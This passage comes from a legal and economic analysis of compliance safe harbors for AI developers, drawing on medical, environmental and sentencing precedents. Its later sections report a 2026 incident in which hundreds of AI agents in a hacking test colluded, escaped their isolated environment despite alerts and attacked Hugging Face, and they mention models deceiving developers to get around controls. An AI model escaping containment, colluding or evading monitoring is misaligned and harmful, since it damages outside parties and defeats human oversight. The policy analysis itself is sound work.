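If Larkfield could pay at most 30 of any penalty, low care would cost it 27 under strong enforcement and standard care would cost it 32, so it would choose low care. A poor company under strong enforcement therefore behaves like a rich one under weak enforcement, and a sound safe harbor for standard care would improve the outcome. Frontier developers can afford a penalty of $80 million, so limited ability to pay matters more for damages after a catastrophe than for penalties before one.

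Insurance could restore some of the incentive to be careful, but only for harms that developers are liable for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes liability rules as given and models insurers that monitor frontier developers to limit their own losses. A safe harbor that removes liability for a kind of harm also removes the insurer's reason to check for it. The paper suggests that if insurers turn out to be good at reducing a certain harm, that is a reason to make developers more liable for it.

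The liable company may also pass the cost on to others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a provider that sells access to its AI model to companies that build products on it and invest in safety. Making the provider liable for accidents encourages safety investment directly, but it also lowers profits across the chain, which leaves less to invest. Either effect can be larger, depending on how safety costs behave. In one version of the paper's model, the provider passes its liability on through higher fees, and neither investment nor profits change. In that case, a safe harbor for the provider would lower its fees without affecting safety.

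Competition makes care more expensive. Suppose high care would delay Larkfield's release by three months, and a rival would take customers worth 10 during the delay. Under strong enforcement, high care would then cost 59 and standard care 52, so Larkfield would take standard care even without a safe harbor. A rule that required high care of both companies would remove most of this cost, because neither could get ahead by skipping it. With a voluntary safe harbor for high care, high care would cost Larkfield 55 including the lost customers, so Larkfield would still choose standard care outside the harbor at 52.

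Companies also benefit from one another's safety work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when a business spends money verifying the AI it deploys, it produces precedents, tools and knowledge that all the others can use. Each business pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does too little verification. How much it does depends on the share of the social cost that it must bear when something goes wrong, and verification disappears as that share approaches zero. A full safe harbor sets the share to zero for anyone who meets its conditions, so the only verification left would be what those conditions require. A legislature could partly make up for this by requiring protected developers to publish their test methods.

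A fixed harbor also does not keep up with new knowledge of the risks. Suppose two years after Larkfield's state adopts its harbor, models are more capable, and standard care leaves expected harm of 70 instead of 40. Larkfield can still get full protection for 20. A court applying reasonable care would expect developers to respond to the new danger, but the harbor protects them until someone rewrites it. Legislators could make each harbor expire after a year or exclude dangers that the developer knew about, as in the previous section.

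Paper compliance is also partly a problem of information, since the regulator can't see whether a certificate reflects real work. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this information gap as the central difficulty of regulating AI and works out which regulatory schemes can succeed despite it. One approach it finds suitable is testing by betting, which measures the evidence against a claim by how much money someone betting against it would have won.

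A deposit would apply a similar idea to the safe harbor. Suppose Larkfield had to deposit 40 to claim the safe harbor, and would lose the deposit but owe no further penalty if an independent check found its work inadequate. Say the check catches paper compliance 60 percent of the time and wrongly fails real standard care 5 percent of the time. Including the average loss of the deposit, paper compliance would cost Larkfield 29 and standard care 22, so it would choose standard care under both strong and weak enforcement. If the check caught paper compliance only 40 percent of the time, paper compliance would cost 21, and Larkfield would choose it again.

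## What compliance defenses have done in other industries

Larkfield's costs and penalties are invented, but legislators have offered real compliance defenses to doctors, polluters and companies that hold personal data. Researchers have studied some of these defenses, along with voluntary codes and certificates, which may give no legal protection but raise the same problem of telling a careful company from one that only has good paperwork. The evidence varies a lot in quality, and the best comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

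### Doctors who followed guidelines

Malpractice claims and insurance premiums rose sharply in the 1980s, and doctors in Maine, as elsewhere, ordered some tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In 1990 the state legislature set up an experiment. Doctors in four specialties could enroll, and those who followed an approved practice guideline would have an affirmative defense if a patient sued. A patient could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence of negligence unless the doctor had raised the guideline first. One guideline covered neck X-rays for crash victims. Emergency doctors tended to X-ray every victim, although victims who are conscious, have no neck pain and show no sign of nerve damage almost never have a neck fracture.

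*Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) reviewed the results for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Enrollment ranged from 58 percent of anesthesiologists to 90 percent of obstetricians and gynecologists. But five years into the project, the state had learned of only one claim in which an enrolled doctor relied on a guideline. The project lapsed around 2000, and supporters concluded that nobody had ever used the defense in court.

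One reason was that the guidelines covered only an estimated 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state. Another was that insurers and defense lawyers, who decided how to fight each case, had little enthusiasm for the idea. Many lawyers thought a jury would prefer a thoughtful doctor to one who worked from a checklist, and none wanted to be the first to test the statute on appeal.

A defense that nobody uses in court could still change how doctors work. A federal health research agency compared obstetric care in Maine during the project's first four years with care there in the previous five years and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Cesarean rates fell among enrolled doctors, but by as much or more in the comparison groups. Enrolled doctors improved more than the others at following the guideline on fetal distress, and they documented their compliance better. The evaluators did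 not check whether babies were healthier as a result. Only one Maine doctor in five reported changing anything because of the project, and many said they had already been following the guidelines.

Comparing Maine with Vermont is much better than having no comparison, but Vermont passed its own guideline defense in 1992, which may have hidden some of the effect in Maine. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of such programs, describes risk-management standards for British maternity services. Obstetrics and gynecology fell from 28 percent of negligence claims in 1995–96 to 16 percent ten years later, but the review reports no evidence that the standards directly affected claims.

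It is still unknown whether Maine's doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests. The GAO, Congress's audit office, tried to find out but lacked the data, partly because the state's main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems (GAO 1995).

Other states had less success. Only 20 percent of eligible obstetricians joined Florida's project on cesarean sections, and its evaluators knew of no case in which an obstetrician had used the defense. Minnesota let a state commissioner approve guidelines as an absolute defense but did not renew the program. It now bars guidelines written by local review organizations from malpractice trials.

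In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 closed Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and judged that a safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in 1 percent of them. In a later account of the Oregon work, which covers 907 closed claims, Mello and Kachalia put the share at under 1 percent.

The larger sample shows why the number is so small. A guideline applied in only about 15 percent of the claims, or roughly 136, even on the generous assumption that every guideline in a national clearinghouse would count. Doctors had followed the guideline in about half of those claims and had usually won anyway, so the safe harbor could have changed the outcome of fewer than ten.

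In roughly 40 of the claims, about 4.5 percent, following a guideline might have prevented the injury. A safe harbor could therefore do more good by persuading doctors to follow guidelines than by changing verdicts, but a review of old claims can't show whether it would persuade them.

Both problems would carry over to AI. A standard can protect a developer only against claims about dangers it covers, and courts already give some credit for following one. If Larkfield's break-in were typical, most disputes would concern something nobody had written a test for. But Oregon's doctors ignored half the guidelines that did apply to them, which suggests that more compliance with an incomplete standard could still prevent a good deal of harm.

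### Written security programs

Ohio adopted a similar defense for data breaches in 2018. A business that has created, maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program can raise the program as an affirmative defense when customers sue in tort, claiming that poor security led to a breach. The program must reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements depend on the business's size and resources and on how sensitive its data is. When the framework's publisher revises it, the business has a year to update its program.

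Other states have copied parts of the idea. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021. That same year, Connecticut protected companies with qualifying programs from punitive damages only, so victims can still recover their losses.

Under Utah's law, a company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach because of that threat. A risk assessment meant to improve security does not count as notice. Under a rule like this, the hospital's lawyers would say that the engineer's memo gave Larkfield notice, and Larkfield's lawyers would call it a risk assessment. Legislators had a good reason to protect assessments, since companies might otherwise stop making them, but the wording could also protect a company that assessed a danger carefully and then ignored it.

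There seems to be no controlled study of whether these laws reduced breaches, and courts have rarely applied them. Such a study would be hard to do because companies don't report every intrusion and criminals attack without regard to state lines. A defense in Ohio also gives only limited protection to a company with customers in every state, particularly since customers can still sue there for breach of contract. Ohio's law is a useful model for drafting a defense tied to a technical standard, but so far it has produced little evidence on whether such a defense makes anyone safer.

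### Credit for compliance programs at sentencing

Since 1991 the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organizations have called for federal judges to reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective program for preventing and detecting crime. The judge starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense, then multiplies it by a range that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at five points. An effective program takes off three. Reporting the crime before the government starts investigating, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility together take off five.

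For a company with a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, a score of five points gives a fine range of $10 million to $20 million. With credit for an effective program, the range is $4 million to $8 million. If the company also reported itself, the range would be $500,000 to $2 million, the lowest on the scale.

Hardly any organizations have earned these reductions. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, counted 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Eleven received credit for an effective program, or about one in 450. Only 1.5 percent received the full reduction for reporting themselves, and 89.6 percent had no compliance program. In fiscal 2025, judges applied the fine guideline to 36 organizations, of which one had an effective program and none had reported its offense (U.S. Sentencing Commission,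 *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*).

Grilli and colleagues, who work for the commission, suggest that the lack of an effective program may contribute to prosecutions. The data are consistent with that but include no comparison group. Seventy percent of the convicted organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and few companies of that size have a formal compliance program, whether or not they break the law. To show that programs prevent crime, the commission would need to know how common programs are among similar companies that were not prosecuted.

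The count also misses the cases where a program helped most. Federal prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges, and large companies often settle without a conviction. A company with a convincing program may therefore never reach a sentencing judge. Critics add that prosecutors negotiate these settlements privately, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a program that earned leniency was any good.

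Grilli and colleagues consider the guidelines' most significant achievement to be the wide acceptance of their criteria for a compliance program. Thousands of companies built programs to meet those criteria even though judges almost never found that a company had met them, presumably because lawyers advised it, prosecutors asked about it, and it looked prudent. Nobody knows whether these companies went on to commit fewer crimes. An AI compliance defense could likewise spread a standard through the industry without often deciding a case.

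The commission's 1990 draft also addressed known dangers. It would ordinarily have denied credit if compliance staff or anyone with substantial managerial authority knew about the violation. Under that rule, the company would have lost its discount if a manager had read the Larkfield memo and done nothing.

### Reporting one's own pollution

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy for companies that find and report their own violations. An environmental fine usually has two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules, and the other, the gravity portion, punishes the violation. If a company discovers the violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it, the agency drops the gravity portion. If the company discovers it some other way and meets the other conditions, the agency cuts that portion by 75 percent.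 Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

The EPA's Audit Policy is only guidance, so a company that reports its own violation has no enforceable right to the reduced penalty. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared violations that companies reported under the policy with those the agency found in its usual way. The self-reported violations were typically relatively minor, and were more likely to involve missing paperwork and less likely to involve illegal emissions.

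Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have kept quiet about them. Reporting a serious violation costs more than reporting a minor one, because the company has to pay for the repair and give up the money it saved by not complying, and it might not qualify for relief anyway. A similar rule for AI could bring in many reports of late filings and few of dangerous models. The graduated fine described earlier, which charges a company for each day it neglects a known danger, would do more to encourage reports of serious dangers if the penalty for hiding them were also large.

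*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a paper Toffel and Short first circulated in 2008, found that facilities that disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less. But the improvement was clear only among facilities with clean records, and Toffel and Short found no evidence of it among those with a history of violations. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the companies had on average earned their relief from enforcement.

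In a 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, the same two researchers studied which industrial facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Their sample was US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

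These results are limited because companies choose whether to report, and a facility whose managers had already decided to improve might have done so without the policy. Comparing similar facilities reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Regulators don't always reward the right companies. In US hazardous-waste enforcement, facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterward, and those with poor records gained more from this than those with good ones. A company that expects frequent inspections can therefore report a minor violation to be inspected less. If the companies with the worst records gain the most from reporting and improve the least afterward, a sensible policy would keep inspecting them.

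This evidence supports reducing penalties when AI developers report their own violations, while keeping outside checks in place. It counts against reducing penalties for a company that has broken its commitments before, and against relaxing scrutiny of everything else a company does because it honestly reported one violation.

### Seals and codes without inspectors

After a 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry faced public distrust and the threat of new laws. Its trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, which required members to accept a set of principles and management codes. In its first decade, the program did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

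King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the industry's self-regulation program, and after the program began, members improved more slowly than other companies. A company could use the program's good name without paying for cleaner production, and membership helped protect its reputation. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will have difficulty regulating itself if it can't punish members that cheat.

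Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later studied nearly 3,000 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. After trying to correct for companies choosing whether to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. But in a companion paper the same year, they estimated that membership reduced industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. This is the most encouraging result here for preventing catastrophes, and the program had no outside enforcement.

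The results may have differed because the two kinds of failure harmed different people. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and halts production, so a manager who learned from the codes how to prevent one had a strong reason to do so. Legal emissions mostly harmed neighbors. An AI accident could mainly harm either the developer or others. Developers have a stronger interest in stopping a model from leaking their secrets than in stopping it from helping a stranger attack someone else. Compliance with a voluntary code is therefore better evidence of care when the developer would suffer most of the harm.

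Online privacy seals had a similar problem when they attracted less trustworthy companies. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites, using independent data on which ones exposed visitors to things like spam and unwanted software. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* reports that TRUSTe's sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine program checked applicants more strictly, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average.

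Obscure or dubious sites have the most reason to apply for a seal, because customers already trust well-known retailers. If the certifier doesn't check applicants carefully, the dubious sites can get one. Edelman measured general safety, while TRUSTe certified privacy policies, so a site could have deserved its seal and still been unsafe. But TRUSTe also settled Federal Trade Commission charges in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

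A legal safe harbor would make this selection worse, because certificates would be most valuable to developers that expected to need protection in court. But few companies build frontier models, and regulators know all of them by name. The public could examine each certified developer individually, which nobody could do with thousands of websites.

### Who chooses the auditor

Large factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

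Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Factories polluted less once their auditors reported accurately, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

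This experiment provides much stronger evidence than the other studies. The researchers assigned factories to the two groups at random, so apart from the audits, the groups should have differed only by chance. They also checked the auditors' reports against physical measurements. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating the checks. It also ran for only two years in one Indian state, and auditors might in time have found new ways to favor factories.

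The audit rules in most of the American AI proposals resemble Gujarat's old system, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result removes one incentive for dishonest audits, but auditors would still hope to be hired again the next year, which was probably the most important incentive in Gujarat. A government office could instead assign auditors at random from a list and pay them from a fee on developers. Random assignment would make less difference than it did in Gujarat because there are only a few developers and qualified auditors, but developers could no longer replace auditors they disliked.

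### The argument that compliance is cosmetic

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made the general case against rewarding compliance programs. Courts and legislatures had come to reduce or remove liability for organizations with internal structures such as a code of conduct, training and a reporting line. Besides criminal sentencing, she discussed workplace harassment, where an employer can sometimes defend itself by pointing to its policy and complaints procedure. She found little evidence that these structures reduced misconduct.

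In her account, a court can easily see whether a company has a policy, but finding out whether anyone follows it is expensive. A company that wants to keep making money from bad conduct will therefore pay for a policy without making sure anyone follows it. The law then deters companies too little, and the economy also pays for many programs that may do nothing. The lawyers, consultants and compliance officers who help work out the details of a vague law benefit from a reading that requires more of their services, whether or not those services work.

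This is the paper compliance that Larkfield could buy in the earlier calculations. The old audits in Gujarat and the TRUSTe seal are both good examples of it.

Defenders of compliance programs reply that some of the evidence against the programs comes from comparing companies that have them with companies that don't. Companies often adopt a program after getting into trouble, so even useful programs could turn up mostly in companies with bad records. Defenders also argue that the improvement at clean facilities that policed themselves shows that some commitments are sincere. They add that even a program started for show brings in people whose job is to find problems, and some of them will take that job seriously.

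Others reply that judges aren't as easy to fool as Krawiec fears, since only eleven organizations in thirty years received credit for a compliance program. This is a good answer for sentencing, where the judge sees the company after its program has failed to prevent a crime. It doesn't apply well to a safe harbor, under which the judge usually isn't supposed to consider whether the program worked. It also doesn't cover prosecutors, who give credit more often and explain it less.

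The better reply is that the law can reward results that someone has checked. Gujarat's auditors had been producing the kind of empty paperwork that Krawiec described, and most became fairly honest when their income stopped depending on the factories they audited. Her argument is therefore strongest against defenses that require only that a document or department exist, as SB 3444's basic route nearly did, and weaker against defenses that depend on outside tests.

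### From common violations to rare disasters

None of these programs was meant to prevent disasters as large as those the AI laws address, and the differences between their industries and AI affect what legislators can learn from them.

| Program | Who checked compliance | What researchers could count | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' guidelines in Maine | A court, if a patient sued | Lawsuits and the care doctors gave | Running the tests in a recognized standard |
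| Sentencing credit | A judge, after a crime | Fines and reductions | A lower penalty after a violation |
| EPA Audit Policy | Government inspectors, though less often after a report | Violations and accidental releases | Credit for reporting one's own violation |
| Responsible Care in its first decade | Nobody outside the industry | Emissions and accidents | A developer's own protocol |
| TRUSTe's privacy seal | A certifier that the website paid | Unsafe websites | A lenient verifier |
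| Gujarat's new audits | Assigned auditors, with repeat measurements | Pollution | Verifiers whom the state assigns and rechecks |

The programs that reduced harm mostly had someone outside the company who could discover a false claim and had no reason to hide it. In Gujarat this was the technician who came back to measure again, and under the Audit Policy it was the inspector. Facilities that expected inspections were the ones that kept their promises. The main exception is the fall in chemical accidents, where companies had their own reasons to be careful. A good record also mattered, which suggests that a defense works better at rewarding companies that are already careful than at reforming careless ones.

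Researchers could learn all this because violations and injuries were common. More than half of Gujarat's factories broke the particulate limit, so repeating a modest number of measurements was enough to expose the auditors. AI catastrophes would be too rare for that. If developers release 20 powerful models a year, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 82 percent. If a badly designed safe harbor doubled the risk of every release, that chance would still be about 67 percent. Legislators could therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about whether their safe harbor had made things worse. At the original level of risk, they would have to wait about 150 years for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one catastrophe.

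Maine's project had a mild form of the same difficulty. Individual doctors are rarely sued, so the evaluators could not tell whether the project had changed the number of claims. They studied how doctors treated patients instead. This approach works if the treatment is known to help. Researchers had good evidence that skipping certain neck X-rays was safe, because they could examine large numbers of patients and count the fractures.

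AI regulators could copy the method by counting events that happen more often than disasters. They could have a second team repeat a sample of a developer's tests and publish how often the verifier had missed a problem. They could also track smaller incidents, such as models gaining access to systems without permission, and check whether developers under a safe harbor had more or fewer of them. A legislature that passed a defense could require and fund this evaluation from the start, and let the defense expire if nobody could show a benefit. Maine made the mistake of providing no money for an evaluation.

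Smaller incidents are an uncertain guide to the risk of disasters, though. Under Responsible Care, pollution and accidents moved in opposite directions at the same companies, so a regulator that looked only at emissions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about accidents. A developer might likewise reduce everyday misuse of its models without making a biological attack any less likely.

Repeat testing also can't reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. The technicians in Gujarat knew what to measure and measured it accurately. If they had been measuring the wrong pollutant, the auditors' readings would have matched theirs, and the neighbors would have been no safer. A second team that repeated all of Larkfield's tests would have confirmed every result, since Larkfield reported them honestly, but it would not have found unprompted break-ins, because none of the tests checked for them.

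## Whether AI safety standards and protocols are good enough to carry a defense

A court that accepts compliance with a standard in place of its own judgment can go wrong if the standard is flawed, just as a team can go wrong by repeating the wrong tests. Because the court is relying on the people who wrote the standard, it needs to know whether they decided how much risk is acceptable or left that to the developer.

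### What the standards require

The main AI standards mostly require a process, such as assessing risks and keeping records, and a company can follow such a process faithfully and still sell a dangerous product. Some safety standards require a result instead. For example, US guidance for large aircraft accepts a system whose failure would be catastrophic only if the chance of failure is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

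| Standard | What a developer does | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023), with a profile for generative AI (2024) | Governs, maps, measures and manages its risks | The company | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Runs a management system for AI, with risk assessments, controls and internal audits | The company | Voluntary; outside bodies certify compliance |
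| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Follows general guidance on managing AI risk | The company | Guidance only |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Assesses four named dangers, sets risk tiers in advance, and reports serious incidents | The company, under the European Commission's supervision | In use by the companies that signed it |
| European harmonized standards | Meets technical requirements, mainly for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software | Partly the standards bodies | Pending |

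The NIST framework helps a company rank its risks but does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Larkfield could follow it by listing unprompted break-ins as a risk, recording the 1-in-1,000 estimate, and having a senior manager accept that risk in writing. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from two international bodies, would be similar. An auditor would check that Larkfield had assessed its risks and operated the controls it chose. The certificate would be accurate but would not help a judge decide whether the release was reasonable.

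These processes still have some value. They would have required someone at Larkfield to answer the engineer's memo instead of ignoring it, and a manager's signature accepting the risk would be useful evidence for the state. But a company can go through the steps without thinking about the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They want the next version of the NIST framework to make companies document how they engaged with safety problems and why they accepted particular trade-offs.

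The EU code comes closest to requiring a level of safety. A company that signs its safety chapter must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must define risk tiers in advance, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Larkfield could not have left break-ins out of its assessment, since they fall under loss of control and probably cyberattacks, but it would have written the tiers itself. A court that relied on the code would defer to outside experts on which dangers to examine, but mostly to Larkfield on how much risk was acceptable.

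The act's schedule gave the Commission power to fine makers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The code is meant to serve until a harmonized standard for those models exists. The pending standards mostly concern high-risk uses, so even when finished they will do little to help a frontier developer accused of creating a catastrophic risk.

A legislature could try to combine these sources, as SB 3444 did by letting compliance with one regime count toward another. But Khan points out that the EU code, the state laws and the federal testing program share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. She adds that loss of control has no accepted measure. Nobody can yet say whether a company that meets one regime's threshold for it would meet another's.

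### Developers' record with their own protocols

American laws mostly rely on protocols that developers write for themselves. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

Companies have weakened these protocols when their circumstances changed. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A safe harbor for developers that follow their own protocols would have given Anthropic the same protection after the rewrite as before, even though the new policy required less.

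A company may have good reasons to weaken its safety protocol, but they don't show that the new protocol is strict enough to excuse the company from a penalty. A pause by one careful company may achieve little if its rivals carry on, and a weak promise that the company expects to keep may be better than a strong one that it expects to break.

Outside evaluations have given AI companies low scores on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average company earned about half of the available points, and only 17 percent of those for protecting its model weights. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, gave no company better than a C+ on its AI Safety Index in 2025. Both evaluations depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a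 company that does good work in private will score badly. But a court would also need to see that work to decide whether to trust the company's protocol.

In the same month as Anthropic's rewrite, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said that it was complying with the law and that a statement in its safety report had clarified ambiguous language in its framework. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

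Whoever was right, the dispute exposes a weakness in any defense based on a company's own protocol. The company can write an ambiguous sentence and later explain what it meant. In contract cases, judges read unclear terms against the party that drafted them, and a legislature could adopt the same rule for safety protocols.

### What was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a real case for testing these ideas. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, one a prototype it never intended to release, when AI agents running on them escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been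 exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the tests in an environment separate from its internal systems and the internet, used software that raised alerts about suspicious activity, and had staff on call to respond. It left off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sound reason for testing this way, but protection then depends almost entirely on isolation and monitoring.

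The report also gives the dates of several warnings:

- **May 26.** By this date, agents in training runs had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw some of this happening.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it.
- **July 5.** After another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.
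- **July 7.** OpenAI resumed the tests.
- **July 8 to 13.** Agents got out through a different flaw, which nobody had known about, and attacked Hugging Face.
- **July 19 and 20.** OpenAI received a new alert, investigated, and connected its agents to the breach, which Hugging Face had announced on July 16.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The alert on June 27 worked and staff investigated it promptly, so on paper the company was following its procedures, but it made the mistake of letting the tests continue after that.

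It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its published Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version mostly required safeguards for models with "High" capabilities before deployment, and required them during development once a model reached the top level, "Critical". OpenAI could therefore argue that the framework required little for an internal test of a model below Critical. METR's reviewers did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to incidents in training and testing. The public evidence therefore shows that the controls failed, but not that OpenAI violated its framework.

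### How regulators responded

Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official in California's emergency services office, told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents met that description. The Institute for Law & AI called it "far from clear" that the hack triggered any existing reporting law.

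Other officials relied on broader powers. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute in its caption. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

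The complaint also states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it. But according to OpenAI's report, the company's own monitoring raised the alert on July 19, and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day. The discrepancy could matter to a judge assessing how well the monitoring worked.

The suit comes close to seeking a penalty for creating risk. Bonta is suing over the danger to the public as well as the damage to Hugging Face, and he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations.

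California already has a narrow compliance defense to both claims. Its Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that nobody can use the unfair competition law against conduct that the Legislature has clearly permitted. By statute, something done under a law's express authority can't be a nuisance. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 permitted its conduct, but that would be difficult because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of using models internally and does not authorize any particular way of testing them.

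### How three defenses might apply to the breach

No court has applied a compliance defense to the breach, and California and OpenAI still dispute the facts. The following analysis describes how the defenses discussed earlier would probably work and is not a statement of law.

A shield like SB 3444's would not apply, because it covered only harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the same conduct had caused a $1 billion loss, OpenAI would have had to show that it met the bill's conditions, most of which concerned the release of a model. It is unclear how a company would meet them for a prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI might instead have relied on having signed the EU code, since the bill treated agreeing to be bound by European requirements as one way to qualify for protection.

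It would also have had to show that it was not reckless. The responders on June 27 knew that agents were leaving each other messages and moving through the internal network. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of this. If a court looked only at what those leaders knew, the company would have a good argument. The shield could then protect a developer better if warnings never reached its senior staff.

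A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would probably help OpenAI less. If Bonta only had to produce contrary evidence, he could quote OpenAI's report, in which the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." If the law required clear and convincing evidence, the case would be closer. OpenAI could point out that it closed the known flaws within two days, told the software's maker about the vulnerability, and then lost control through a different flaw. The state would answer that agents had just taken over an internal service, so OpenAI should have expected them to look for another way out.

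SB 1047 would have raised a preliminary problem. Its ban on unreasonably risky models and its duties before a model's use did not apply to use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". The state would have had to argue that these tests were not reasonable, or rely on the duties that applied before training, such as adopting cybersecurity protections. If it got past that, a court would have weighed the four considerations in the bill:

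- **Quality of the protocol.** OpenAI had real controls, but concluded afterward that it needed several independent ones for each security goal.
- **How well the company followed it.** The alerts worked and staff responded, but they let the tests continue.
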